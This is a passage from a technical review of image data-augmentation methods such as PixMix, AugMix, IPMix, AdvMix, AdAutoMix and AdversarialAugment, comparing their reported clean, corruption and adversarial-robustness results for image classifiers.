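| 300,000 photographs from the web | 80.4 | 65.5 | 5.3 |
| Colour fractals | 79.7 | 67.7 | 4.5 |
| Feature visualisations | 78.5 | 69.7 | 8.5 |
| Colour fractals and feature visualisations | 79.7 | 69.5 | 7.1 |

Every collection raised accuracy on corrupted images by at least 12 points over ordinary training, so that benefit doesn't require fractals. Hendrycks and colleagues' own pictures raised it further, which they took as evidence that structural complexity matters. The attack results fit this explanation less well. Among the earlier collections, black-and-white fractals gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, but accuracy under attack was 1.8%, compared with 3.2% for ordinary training.

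Most of the gain under attack came from the feature visualisations. These images contain patterns that neural networks respond to strongly, so training a classifier to ignore them may remove some of the sensitivity that an attack exploits. Another variant supports this explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues computed new visualisations for the current network throughout training, which raised robust accuracy to 9.4%, with clean accuracy at 78.9%. This also made training substantially slower, and the network was worse at detecting unrelated images than with standard PixMix.

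They also varied the shape of the Beta distributions and the maximum number of rounds, from 2 to 4. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images stayed between 68.4% and 69.5%, so the choice of pictures mattered more than these settings.

### AugMix: mixing an image with altered copies of itself

PixMix combines two possible causes of robustness, distractor images and altered copies of the original. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, had used only the altered copies. Their program makes three copies, applies a random chain of one to three operations to each, and averages them with random weights. It then blends this average with the original picture:

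x̃ = m·x + (1 − m) · (w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + w₃·c₃)

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the altered copies, the weights w sum to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. A long chain of alterations can make a picture unrecognisable. Averaging the results of several short chains gives variety while keeping the image close to the original. The label stays the same, and the method adds no second object or unrelated pattern.

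AugMix also adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions for an image and two of its mixed versions. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the three lists of predicted probabilities and M is their average, the penalty is proportional to

⅓ · (KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M))

KL(p‖M) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / Mₖ) measures how far a prediction p is from the average prediction M. In a problem with two classes, suppose the network gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.7, and the mean of the three KL values is 0.11. If all three predictions were the same, the mean would be zero, whether or not they were correct. The ordinary loss on the unaltered image trains the network to predict the label.

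On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a Wide ResNet had an error of 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% with a single random chain of operations per image. Averaging several chains lowered the error to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 11.2%. Accuracy on clean images, averaged over four networks, rose from 94.6% to 94.9%. On ImageNet, the mean corruption error fell from 80.6 to 68.4. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded blur, noise, brightness and contrast changes from their operations, so the network did not simply train on the test corruptions.

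Those experiments did not include an attack such as PGD. AugMix's robust accuracy in the PixMix comparison comes from a version without the consistency penalty, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because it at least triples the memory needed per batch. They also tested PixMix with only altered copies mixed in. Its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 65.9%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training and 69.5% for full PixMix. But its robust accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was 3.3%, almost the same as the 3.2% for ordinary training. Mixing in only distractors from the mixing set did better than this on both measures, with 68.9% accuracy on corrupted images and 5.8% robust accuracy.

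### IPMix: adding patches and random masks

*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combines the AugMix structure with distractors at several scales. It keeps the original label throughout to avoid manifold intrusion, the label conflict that Guo and colleagues described.

IPMix builds three versions of each picture. For each version, it either applies ordinary photo operations or mixes in other images, usually across a patch of random size. The patch can cover the whole picture, and its content is either a distractor or an altered copy of the original. The mixing rule is

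x̃ = B ⊙ x + (1 − B) ⊙ z

where z is the partner. The mask B is 1 outside the patch, so the original remains untouched there, and has a random value λ inside it. IPMix also uses multiplication and random masks that take some pixels or individual colour values from the partner. Finally, it averages the three versions and blends the result with the original, as AugMix does. The collection contains about 13,000 pictures, including fractals and 4,000 feature visualisations.

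Huang and colleagues compared IPMix with PixMix on CIFAR-100 using a 40-layer Wide ResNet. IPMix reached 80.6% accuracy on clean images and 71.4% on corrupted images, compared with 79.6% and 68.9% for PixMix. They also attacked four networks trained with IPMix, using 20-step PGD at an L-infinity limit of 2/255. The table shows the networks' accuracy in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 corrupted | CIFAR-100 PGD |
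|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 91.4 | 25.6 | 71.4 | 10.6 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 92.5 | 23.6 | 73.4 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.6 | 20.0 | 70.1 | 4.4 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 91.4 | 6.8 | 71.9 | 3.1 |

The four networks differ by only about one point on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but their robust accuracy ranges from 6.8% to 25.6%. Good performance on corrupted images is therefore a poor predictor of how a network will perform under even a small attack.

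Removing parts of IPMix shows that the two goals can conflict. Without photo operations, the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images rose from 28.6% to 34%, but robust accuracy under the same PGD attack improved from 10.6% to 12.2%. Without whole-image mixing, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. The results table appears to have swapped the headings for adversarial error and prediction stability, and the accompanying discussion confirms the reading used here. Huang and colleagues suggest that diverse photo operations may weaken the defence against attacks.

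IPMix was less sensitive than PixMix to the choice of distractors. Across six distractor collections, including random contours and dead leaves, its error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images stayed between 28.4% and 29.2%. This comparison did not include an attack, so it does not show whether feature visualisations have a special role under PGD.

The benefits of PixMix did not carry over to a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Huang and colleagues trained one from scratch on CIFAR-10, where PixMix lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 71.6%, while IPMix kept it at about the same level, 80.8%. Robust accuracy was 8.7% with ordinary training, 9.0% with PixMix, 19.7% with AugMix and 24.2% with IPMix. These figures again assume that the two headings are swapped. AugMix, using altered copies alone, improved this network's robustness more than PixMix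 did with distractors, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet.

### S²-FracMix: fractals in selected patches

More recent work tries to place the distractor where it will be most useful. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, objected that PixMix and IPMix cover the whole object with a fractal and may destroy important details. Their method computes a saliency map, takes patches at one half and one quarter of the image's height and width, and keeps only those that are salient enough. If the random threshold is 0.7, for example, at least 30% of the patch must have saliency above 0.7.

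The program blends each accepted patch with a fractal at a weight of 0.2. It rotates the salient pixels by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest, then enlarges the patch to the size of the full picture. Finally, it blends the enlarged patches with the original:

x̃ = α·x + (1 − α) · (average of the enlarged patches)

Here α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label stays the same. For example, mixing a patch value of 0.6 with a fractal value of 0.9 gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. The fractal's weight in the final image is 0.2 × (1 − α), so it averages 0.1 and never exceeds 0.2.

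Islam and colleagues' algorithm blends the fractal with the whole patch and then stretches that patch across the picture. A weak, partly blurred fractal therefore reaches the background too, although they describe the fractals as confined to salient regions. Their comparison suggests the fractals' location has a modest effect. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, clean accuracy was 92.78% with fractals in patches and 92.27% with fractals over the entire image.

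They explain the benefit with an expansion like the one for mixup. If the fractal pattern F averages to zero and varies independently of the picture, the first-order term disappears. The second-order term adds a penalty to the loss. For the two-class ReLU classifier from the mixup analysis, it becomes

(λ²/6) · mean of g(1 − g) · variance of ∇f·F

where λ is the fractal weight within the patch and F is restricted to the salient region. This closely resembles the mixup penalty R₂, with fractals in place of other training images. At λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.0067, compared with 0.083 for mixup at α = 1. The penalty reduces the network's sensitivity in directions along which fractals vary. An attacker can choose any direction within the limit, including those that fractals rarely cover, which may explain why distractors protect so weakly against PGD.

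The main results come from the full system, which applies one of four methods, chosen at random, to each training image: the fractal method, mixup, CutMix or ResizeMix, which pastes in a shrunken copy of another image. Standard mixup and CutMix blend labels, so these results do not isolate the effect of keeping the label. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 78.04% with ordinary training, 81.73% with the fractal method alone and 82.74% with all four methods.

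Islam and colleagues compared their method with other mixup methods only under FGSM, which is weak evidence of robustness because the attack takes a single step. Their CIFAR-100 network had an error of 72.52%, compared with 75.66% for AdAutoMix, a method that learns how to mix images, and 88.24% for CutMix. The table doesn't give the perturbation size, so these errors are hard to compare with results elsewhere.

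In a separate comparison under the PixMix protocol, which uses 20-step PGD at 2/255, S²-FracMix had an error of 89.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.9% for PixMix. Its robust accuracy was therefore 10.8%, almost the same as the 10.6% that IPMix reached in 2023 with a 40-layer Wide ResNet. Islam and colleagues also claim a clean error 2.8 points below that of PixMix, 19.8% against 22.6%, but 22.6% is the PixMix error on ImageNet. The PixMix error on CIFAR-100 was 20.3%, so the difference is only half a point.

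### Partners from generative models

Mixing a fractal into a photo of a dog can add edges and texture, but it cannot show how the dog would look in different light. Generative models can make such changes. DiffuseMix (2024) uses a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. According to *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), DiffuseMix blends the generated image with the original and then overlays a fractal. Like RandMix, DiffuseMix uses a generative model but does not search for the mixture that the classifier gets wrong.

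Unlike a distractor, the generated image should still show the labelled object, so training on it encourages the network to ignore changes in appearance. This works only if the generator preserves the class. Islam and colleagues warn that editing whole pictures is slow and can produce unrealistic images or images that no longer match their labels.

InstructMixup extends S²-FracMix by using a generative model to change the texture, lighting or style of each salient patch according to a written instruction. It makes and stores these edits before training, so the generator does not slow down the training loop. It discards an edit if a separate pretrained classifier predicts a class other than the label. The remaining steps are those of S²-FracMix: blend in a fractal at a weight of 0.2, rotate or blur, enlarge, and mix with the original picture.

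The check helps keep the labels correct, but it may also remove useful examples. If an edited image of a dog still looks like a dog to a person but the checking classifier labels it a cat, the program discards it. That image might have exposed a weakness that the new classifier shares.

The gains in clean accuracy over S²-FracMix are small. Accuracy rose from 82.74% to 82.94% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and from 78.54% to 78.74% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ordinary training reached 78.04% and 76.83% respectively, so S²-FracMix had already achieved most of the improvement without generated edits. Islam and colleagues also claim better results on adversarially perturbed images. As in the earlier system, they combine their method with mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix, so the full result does not measure the effect of generated patches alone.

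### When the label records the distractor

Keeping the original label teaches a network to ignore the distractor. Noisy mixup, which Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) developed in *Boundary Thickness and Robustness in Learning Models*, instead trains the network to become less certain as the distractor makes up more of the image. It adds images of random noise to the training data and gives them an extra label, "none". Mixup then blends these images with ordinary ones. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% noise gets the label 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "none", whereas PixMix would keep the full label "dog".

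The aim is to remove abrupt changes from one confident prediction to another. Yang and colleagues measure this with boundary thickness. They draw a straight line between two images that the network assigns to different classes, and measure the part where the difference between the two class probabilities lies within a fixed range, such as 0 to 0.75. Boundary thickness is the average length of this part. They found that noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup and improved resistance to several attacks and image corruptions.

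However, thickness alone does not determine robustness. For a linear two-class classifier with score w·x, the two class probabilities differ by 0.75 when the score is log 7, or about 1.95, so the thickness at right angles to the boundary is 1.95/‖w‖. Doubling all the weights halves this thickness but leaves every decision, and therefore robust accuracy, unchanged.

In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) added images from outside the classification task to the training data without blending them into other images. They labeled each added image with the same probability for every class, such as 0.1 in a ten-class problem. This was meant to weaken features that also occur in unrelated images and so are poor evidence for any class.

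In a two-class example, suppose a texture adds w to the score for "dog", and an unrelated image contains that texture and nothing else that affects the score. The network then predicts "dog" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With a label of one half for each class, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is p − ½. At w = 2, this is 0.38, so training lowers w. The gradient is zero only at w = 0, where the texture no longer affects the prediction. The unrelated images do not lower the weights of features that appear only in real dog pictures. Lee and colleagues reported improvements in both ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet.

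Making a network uncertain about unrelated images does not by itself reliably protect it against attacks. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method for detecting such images, also trains for this uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.7% to 7.1% under 20-step PGD at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, it left robust accuracy at about 3% and accuracy on corrupted images at about 49%, both close to ordinary training. The web photographs collected for Outlier Exposure were more useful when PixMix mixed them into training images and kept the original labels, which gave 5.3% accuracy under the same attack and 65.5% on corrupted images.

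## Choosing the mix to defeat the classifier

PixMix and IPMix pick their distractors at random, without considering which mistakes the network currently makes. Late in training, the network may classify most of these mixtures correctly and learn little from them. A program can instead search for a mixture that the current network gets wrong, much as adversarial training searches for pixel changes that raise the loss. But the loss also rises when the picture no longer shows the labelled object, so an unrestricted search tends to produce wrongly labelled training images, and much of the design of these methods is meant to prevent this.

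### How AdvMix builds a training image

AdvMix runs its search inside StyleGAN, a generative network with two stages. The first turns random numbers into a code, and the second, the decoder, turns the code into an image. For faces, the code has 18 rows of 512 numbers. The early rows control coarse properties such as pose, and the later rows mostly control the colour scheme. Gowal and colleagues assume that only the early rows can affect the label. Below, c stands for the early (content) rows and s for the later (style) rows.

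The program builds a training image as follows:

1. Encode the training picture, that is, find a code (c, s) that StyleGAN decodes into a close copy of it.
2. Keep c and replace s with a style code that StyleGAN generates from random numbers.
3. Adjust the new style code with gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss on the decoded picture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from several random styles and keep the picture with the highest loss.
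5. Train the classifier on that picture with the original label.

Step 3 is PGD on the style code instead of on the pixels:

s ← Π( s + α · sign(∇ₛ L(θ, dec(c, s), y)) )

Here dec is the decoder. In Gowal and colleagues' published code, the first 8 rows are content and the other 10 are style. Training starts from five random styles and takes seven steps of α = 0.005 from each. The projection Π keeps every number within 0.03 of its starting value, so the search stays close to styles that StyleGAN produces naturally. Without this limit, the search could reach codes that decode into implausible faces.

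The program encodes each image by optimisation, starting from StyleGAN's average code and taking 2,000 gradient steps to make the decoded image match the target, both in its pixels and in the responses of VGG-16, a pretrained network. Several codes can decode into the same image, and some give poor results once the style changes. The program therefore also swaps in a random style at each step, and a second loss term penalises codes whose swapped version looks too different from the target. Each dataset is encoded only once, before classifier training begins.

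The classifier's training objective has the same form as ordinary adversarial training, with style codes in place of pixel perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over s ∈ S of L(θ, dec(c, s), y) ]

S is the set of allowed styles. RandMix replaces the inner maximum with a single random style:

x̃ = dec(c, s), with s drawn at random from StyleGAN

If s comes from another training image, the result combines the content of the first image with the style of the second. Unlike mixup, neither method averages the two codes, since an average of two valid styles might not be a valid style. Both methods can change pixel values by much more than a norm-bounded attack allows. AdvMix computes 35 gradients through StyleGAN and the classifier for each training image, while RandMix only decodes one image.

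### Coloured digits and a biased generator

Gowal and colleagues first tested RandMix and AdvMix on Color-MNIST, a version of MNIST in which each digit class has its own typical colour in the training set. The test set uses random colours, so a classifier that relies on colour fails. Both methods beat ordinary training, mixup and adversarial training at every strength of this colour bias. Here StyleGAN produced all the colours about equally often, so random draws covered them well.

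Gowal and colleagues next made some colours rare by training StyleGAN mostly on zeros of a single colour, then used it to train a five-layer network. Clean accuracy was 97.63% with RandMix and 98.79% with AdvMix, so AdvMix's search roughly halved the error. They thought the gap was small because every colour contained some red, green and blue, which let the network learn about other combinations indirectly.

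To get a stronger effect, they restricted the digits to pure red, green or blue and used a linear classifier. The table gives the classifier's clean accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Unbiased generator | 99% red | 99.9% red |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandMix | 88.55 | 83.18 | 53.56 |
| AdvMix | 85.07 | 85.02 | 85.00 |

When green and blue digits were rare in StyleGAN's training data, RandMix seldom drew them and the classifier performed badly on them. AdvMix was almost unaffected, because these digits raised the loss and so its search selected them. But with an unbiased generator, RandMix was 3.5 points better than AdvMix. Gowal and colleagues suggest that unstable adversarial training could explain the gap.

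The gradient steps may not be the main reason for AdvMix's advantage. If the generator reproduces the colour shares of its training data, then at 99.9% red a single draw is green or blue 0.1% of the time, but at least one of five draws is green or blue 0.5% of the time. RandMix reached 83.18% accuracy when about 1% of its draws were green or blue, so picking the worst of five random styles, a simpler method that the comparison does not include, might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

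### Smiles and other face attributes

CelebA is a large collection of face photographs with forty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers for four of them, but withheld the names of three because of their "sensitive connotation". AdvMix and RandMix used a StyleGAN model that others had already trained. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with L-infinity limits for adversarial training.

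| Training method | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49 | 90.22 | 83.52 | 78.05 |
| mixup | 97.22 | 90.95 | 85.16 | 76.80 |
| Cutout | 96.92 | 90.44 | 84.94 | 76.59 |
| CutMix | 97.18 | 90.88 | 85.67 | 78.50 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 95.34 | 91.11 | 81.43 | 76.61 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 95.22 | 89.29 | 79.46 | 74.39 |
| RandMix | 96.70 | 90.36 | 84.49 | 76.41 |
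| AdvMix | 97.56 | 92.29 | 85.65 | 79.47 |

On "smiling", AdvMix reduced the error from 9.78% to 7.71%, a relative reduction of 21%. It was the best method on three attributes and within 0.02 points of CutMix on attribute 3. RandMix improved on ordinary training by only 0.14 points on "smiling" and was 1.64 points worse on attribute 4. Since both methods used the same generator, the extra face data used to train StyleGAN cannot by itself explain AdvMix's gains.

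Gowal and colleagues write that adversarial training "consistently trades off clean accuracy" for robustness. Seven of the eight results fit that description, but for "smiling", adversarial training at 4/255 improved clean accuracy by 0.89 points.

They also attacked the classifiers with AdvMix's own style search, using ten starting styles and twenty steps for each test image. An image counts as correct only if the search finds no misclassified variant. The table gives robust accuracy on CelebA under this attack, in per cent, with each style number allowed to move by up to 0.03 from its random starting value.

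| Training method | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.35 | 18.60 | 3.31 | 0.23 |
| mixup | 50.48 | 30.49 | 3.51 | 0.03 |
| Cutout | 61.58 | 17.55 | 2.91 | 0.14 |
| CutMix | 32.86 | 15.46 | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 48.91 | 60.93 | 52.92 | 9.74 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 45.01 | 56.19 | 62.71 | 5.68 |
| RandMix | 39.41 | 23.51 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
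| AdvMix | 84.29 | 74.55 | 69.55 | 47.95 |

AdvMix did best on every attribute, but it had trained against a shorter version of the same attack. Adversarial training on pixels did not include this attack. At 4/255, it still beat RandMix on all four attributes, even though RandMix had trained on random style changes. Random styles gave almost no protection against a search over styles, just as random noise failed in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment. Gowal and colleagues did not test AdvMix under a norm-bounded attack, so we can't tell from these results whether it resists small pixel changes.

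### What AdvMix assumes about the images

Keeping the original label is correct only if the style doesn't affect it. If the task were to detect make-up, for instance, a new style could add make-up to a face labelled "none". Choosing styles at random would occasionally cause this mistake, but AdvMix would search for such styles, because the classifier's correct answer of "make-up" would count as an error. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that label and style can rarely be separated cleanly.

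Even for smiles, style is somewhat related to the label in photographs. In one set of five generated faces, AdvMix changed the ordinary classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" on four. Brighter skin and rosier cheeks made the classifier more likely to answer "smiling". Gowal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise flash photography, since people often smile in flash photographs. The colour change doesn't move the mouth, so the original label should still be correct. But a classifier that ignores this cue would lose some accuracy if the cue were equally useful in the test photographs. Accuracy rose instead, which they attribute to a slight difference in style between the training and test sets.

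Attribute 4 is harder to interpret. The style search fooled the ordinary classifier on almost every image, which could mean that the classifier relied heavily on style or that the new styles changed the attribute itself, making its labels wrong. Without knowing the attribute's name, readers can't tell which by inspecting the images. Widespread label errors are less likely, though, because AdvMix raised clean accuracy by 1.42 points, and training on many wrong labels would usually lower it.

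The method also relies on the encoder to preserve the labelled attribute, but the encoder's loss compares only pixels and general visual features. A slight smile could therefore disappear from the reconstruction while the label stays "smiling". Any such errors would affect both AdvMix and RandMix, so they cannot explain the difference between them.

Finally, the search can only use variations that the generator can produce. AdvMix worked well when only 0.1% of the generator's training digits were green or blue, but it could not have found a colour that the generator never learned. For faces, it changes colour, lighting and make-up but not pose. Gowal and colleagues also shrank the generated faces to 64 by 64 pixels before classification, which removes much of the fine detail that the style rows control.

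### Adversarial AutoMixup: a mixer that learns to raise the loss

AdvMix runs a new search for every picture. *Adversarial AutoMixup* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network, the mixer, to produce difficult mixtures directly. The method, AdAutoMix, builds on AutoMix, which trains the mixer and classifier to minimise the same loss. That encourages the mixer to make easy pictures, and Qin and colleagues argue that the classifier then overfits to them. AdAutoMix therefore trains the mixer to increase the classifier's loss.

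The mixer takes three training images by default, together with random weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ that sum to 1. An attention mechanism compares the features of the images and produces a mask for each one. The three mask values at each pixel sum to 1, and the mixture is

x̃ = P₁ ⊙ x₁ + P₂ ⊙ x₂ + P₃ ⊙ x₃

ỹ = λ₁·y₁ + λ₂·y₂ + λ₃·y₃

This is a label-mixing method, and the label depends only on the weights λ. The mixer could therefore raise the loss by hiding the image with the largest weight. To discourage this, AdAutoMix uses a teacher, a copy of the classifier with slowly changing weights. After each update, the program sets

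teacher weights ← ξ · teacher weights + (1 − ξ) · classifier weights

with ξ close to 1. The mixer is then trained to maximise

classifier loss − β · teacher loss + (1 − β) · similarity

where the similarity term measures how closely the teacher's features for the mixture match those for the source images. Qin and colleagues set β = 0.3. Suppose one mixture gives a classifier loss of 2.0, a teacher loss of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.8. Its score is 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.56 = 2.26. A ruined picture with losses of 2.5 for both networks and a similarity of 0.2 scores only 2.5 − 0.75 + 0.14 = 1.89. The mixer thus learns to produce pictures that the classifier finds hard but the teacher still recognises. The classifier trains on these mixtures, on ordinary mixup blends and on the original images.

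The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.04 | 61.68 | 76.83 |
| mixup | 79.12 | 63.86 | 77.12 |
| PuzzleMix | 81.13 | 65.81 | 77.54 |
| AutoMix | 82.04 | 67.33 | 77.91 |
| AdAutoMix | 82.32 | 69.19 | 78.04 |

AutoMix had already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary training. Reversing the mixer's goal and adding a third image brought a further 1.86 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but only 0.28 on CIFAR-100 and 0.13 on ImageNet.

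In a shorter experiment on CIFAR-100, the adversarial mixer outperformed a cooperative one only when the teacher and similarity terms restrained it. A ResNet-18 trained with the adversarial mixer alone reached 79.38% clean accuracy after 200 epochs. Adding ordinary mixup and original images raised this to 80.04%, about the same as the 80.02% from AutoMix, a cooperative mixer. When Qin and colleagues also added the teacher and similarity terms, accuracy rose to 81.55%.

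Evidence of robustness to attack is limited. On CIFAR-100, AdAutoMix had 24.3% accuracy under single-step FGSM with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, compared with 17.3% for AutoMix and 11.8% for CutMix. Islam and colleagues list matching error rates for CutMix and AdAutoMix in their S²-FracMix comparison, so they probably used this limit too. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AdAutoMix had 51.4% accuracy and AutoMix 50.8%, a small difference compared with the gains from PixMix.

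*Single Domain Generalization with Model-aware Parametric Batch-wise Mixup* (2025) also trains a network to mix data, but with a different adversary, a discriminator trained to distinguish mixed features from real ones. The mixer is trained to make the two indistinguishable. This adversarial training keeps the mixed features realistic, whereas AdAutoMix uses its teacher and similarity terms for that purpose.

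### AdversarialAugment: a search over network weights

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, moved the search from the generator's code to its weights. Their method, AdversarialAugment or AdA, starts with an image-to-image network, which takes a picture and returns a picture. One choice is EDSR, a network for increasing image resolution. Small changes to its weights alter the colours or details of the output. AdA looks for the weight changes that make the classifier fail:

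max over δ of L(θ, c(x; φ + δ), y), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ν·‖φᵢ‖ in every layer i

Here c is the image-to-image network, φ its original weights and δ the change to them. For CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues found that ν = 0.015, which lets the weights in each layer change by at most 1.5% of their overall size, gave varied pictures without destroying their content. If a picture still differs too much from the original on a standard measure of structural similarity, the program reduces the change. The classifier trains on the result with the original label. AdA is related to the mixing methods but is not one of them, because it needs no second image.

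DeepAugment, an older method, also alters the weights of image-to-image networks, but with random, hand-designed operations. Calian and colleagues compared it with AdA on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50. They attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, a gradient attack, at an L2 limit of 0.5 and at L-infinity limits of 1/255 and 2/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and AdA uses EDSR throughout.

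| Training method | Clean | Corrupted | L2 0.5 | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.17 | 70.63 | 0.00 | 17.37 | 0.47 |
| AdA | 93.37 | 84.53 | 9.28 | 72.41 | 41.13 |
| DeepAugment | 92.60 | 88.06 | 3.46 | 60.16 | 23.55 |
| DeepAugment and AdA | 91.17 | 87.63 | 26.31 | 76.63 | 56.33 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.42 | 92.01 | 2.87 | 62.78 | 23.21 |
| All three | 94.92 | 92.17 | 18.63 | 77.72 | 49.95 |
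| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 86.08 | 76.36 | 51.66 | 82.32 | 78.20 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 91.02 | 82.58 | 67.06 | 85.98 | 79.77 |

Random changes gave better accuracy on corrupted images, but the search gave better robust accuracy. At 2/255, AdA reached 41.1% and DeepAugment 23.6%, although neither had trained on direct changes to the input pixels. DeepAugment uses two image-to-image networks and a wide range of hand-designed operations, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between AdvMix and RandMix. AdA's result is also well above the 17.9% that PixMix achieved on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at the same limit, even though AdA faced a stronger attack. The two experiments used different networks, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

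Calian and colleagues think changing the early layers of an image-to-image network may resemble adding a small perturbation to its input. This would explain why AdA offers some protection against norm-bounded attacks. Its robust accuracy remained far below that of adversarial training, which reached 78% to 80% at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Adding AdA to DeepAugment and AugMix roughly doubled robust accuracy at that limit, but barely changed accuracy on corrupted images and lowered clean accuracy by half a point.

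The results depended heavily on the choice of image-to-image network. With a compressive autoencoder, which blurs small images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 75.18%. On ImageNet, with images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, the same autoencoder was useful alongside three other networks. Using all four with DeepAugment and AugMix cut the mean corruption error from 70.05 to 62.90, while clean accuracy fell from 71.57% to 69.26%.

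Protection against attacks on ImageNet was weak. Under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, the best combination, DeepAugment with AdA using EDSR, had a robust accuracy of 42.67% at an L2 limit of 0.5, compared with 15.40% for ordinary training. At L-infinity limits of 1/255 and 2/255, it reached only 12.83% and 1.16%, compared with 0.23% and 0.01% for ordinary training.

Calian and colleagues proved that idealised versions of both AdA and DeepAugment learn the correct classifier as the training set grows, provided that their changes include every corruption that will occur later and never alter the true label. The proof concerns unlimited data, which matters because a generator may produce useful images too rarely for random sampling to be effective, as the 99.9% red generator did with green and blue digits.

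To check the coverage condition, they tried to reproduce the 15 standard CIFAR-10 corruptions by adjusting network weights. EDSR reached an average structural similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical, and the autoencoder reached 0.84. Both imitated most corruptions well but had trouble with brightness changes and snow. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the classifier would respond to the imitation as it does to the real corruption.

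AdA needs several backward passes through the image-to-image network for every training picture, so it takes about as much computation as adversarial training. DeepAugment can prepare its pictures in advance. Learned searches also haven't become the standard answer to image corruption, despite the extra computation. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), the top models for corruption robustness on RobustBench rely only on rule-based augmentation.

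### Diffusion models and difficult training images

A diffusion model can also create difficult examples by combining a picture with a written description. *GeNIe* (Koohpayegani, Singh et al., 2023) adds noise to a picture from one class, then has the model remove the noise while following a prompt for another class. A photo of a dog with the prompt "a photo of a cat" can become a cat in the dog's original surroundings. The new picture is labelled "cat" instead of being given a blend of the two labels. A classifier that relies on the background would probably misclassify it.

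The amount of noise determines whether the label is correct. With too little, the dog remains visible under the label "cat". With too much, the original background disappears and the example becomes easy. A version called GeNIe-Ada tries five noise levels, from 50% to 90% of the maximum, and uses the classifier's features to choose among them:

d(r) = (Z(r) − Z_S) · (Z_T − Z_S) / ‖Z_T − Z_S‖

Z_S and Z_T are the features of the source picture and of an example from the target class, and Z(r) are the features of the picture made at noise level r. The value d(r) measures how far the picture has moved from source to target. If d is 1.0, 1.4, 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5 at the five levels, the largest jump comes between 60% and 70%, so the program chooses 70%. At that level, the picture should show the target class but still resemble the source as closely as possible.

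GeNIe-Ada uses the classifier mainly to keep labels correct and does not search for the highest loss. Koohpayegani and colleagues suggest also choosing class pairs that the classifier often confuses. They tested the method on tasks with few training images per class and on datasets with many rare classes, and reported higher clean accuracy than with mixup, CutMix and several other diffusion methods.

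In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier only on synthetic images and used real photographs to monitor its progress. Whenever accuracy on the photographs stopped improving, they generated new images that the current classifier was unsure about and added them to the training set.

At each step of noise removal, a diffusion model follows a direction that makes the picture more realistic and closer to its prompt. Deliberate Practice adds a second direction:

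new direction = usual direction + ω · ∇H

The entropy of the classifier's predictions, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is highest when all classes have the same probability. The coefficient ω sets how strongly this term affects the image, and ω = 0 gives ordinary sampling. Since the classifier classifies an unfinished picture, the program first estimates in one step what the picture would look like without noise. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate because classifiers trained without noise tend to give unstable guidance.

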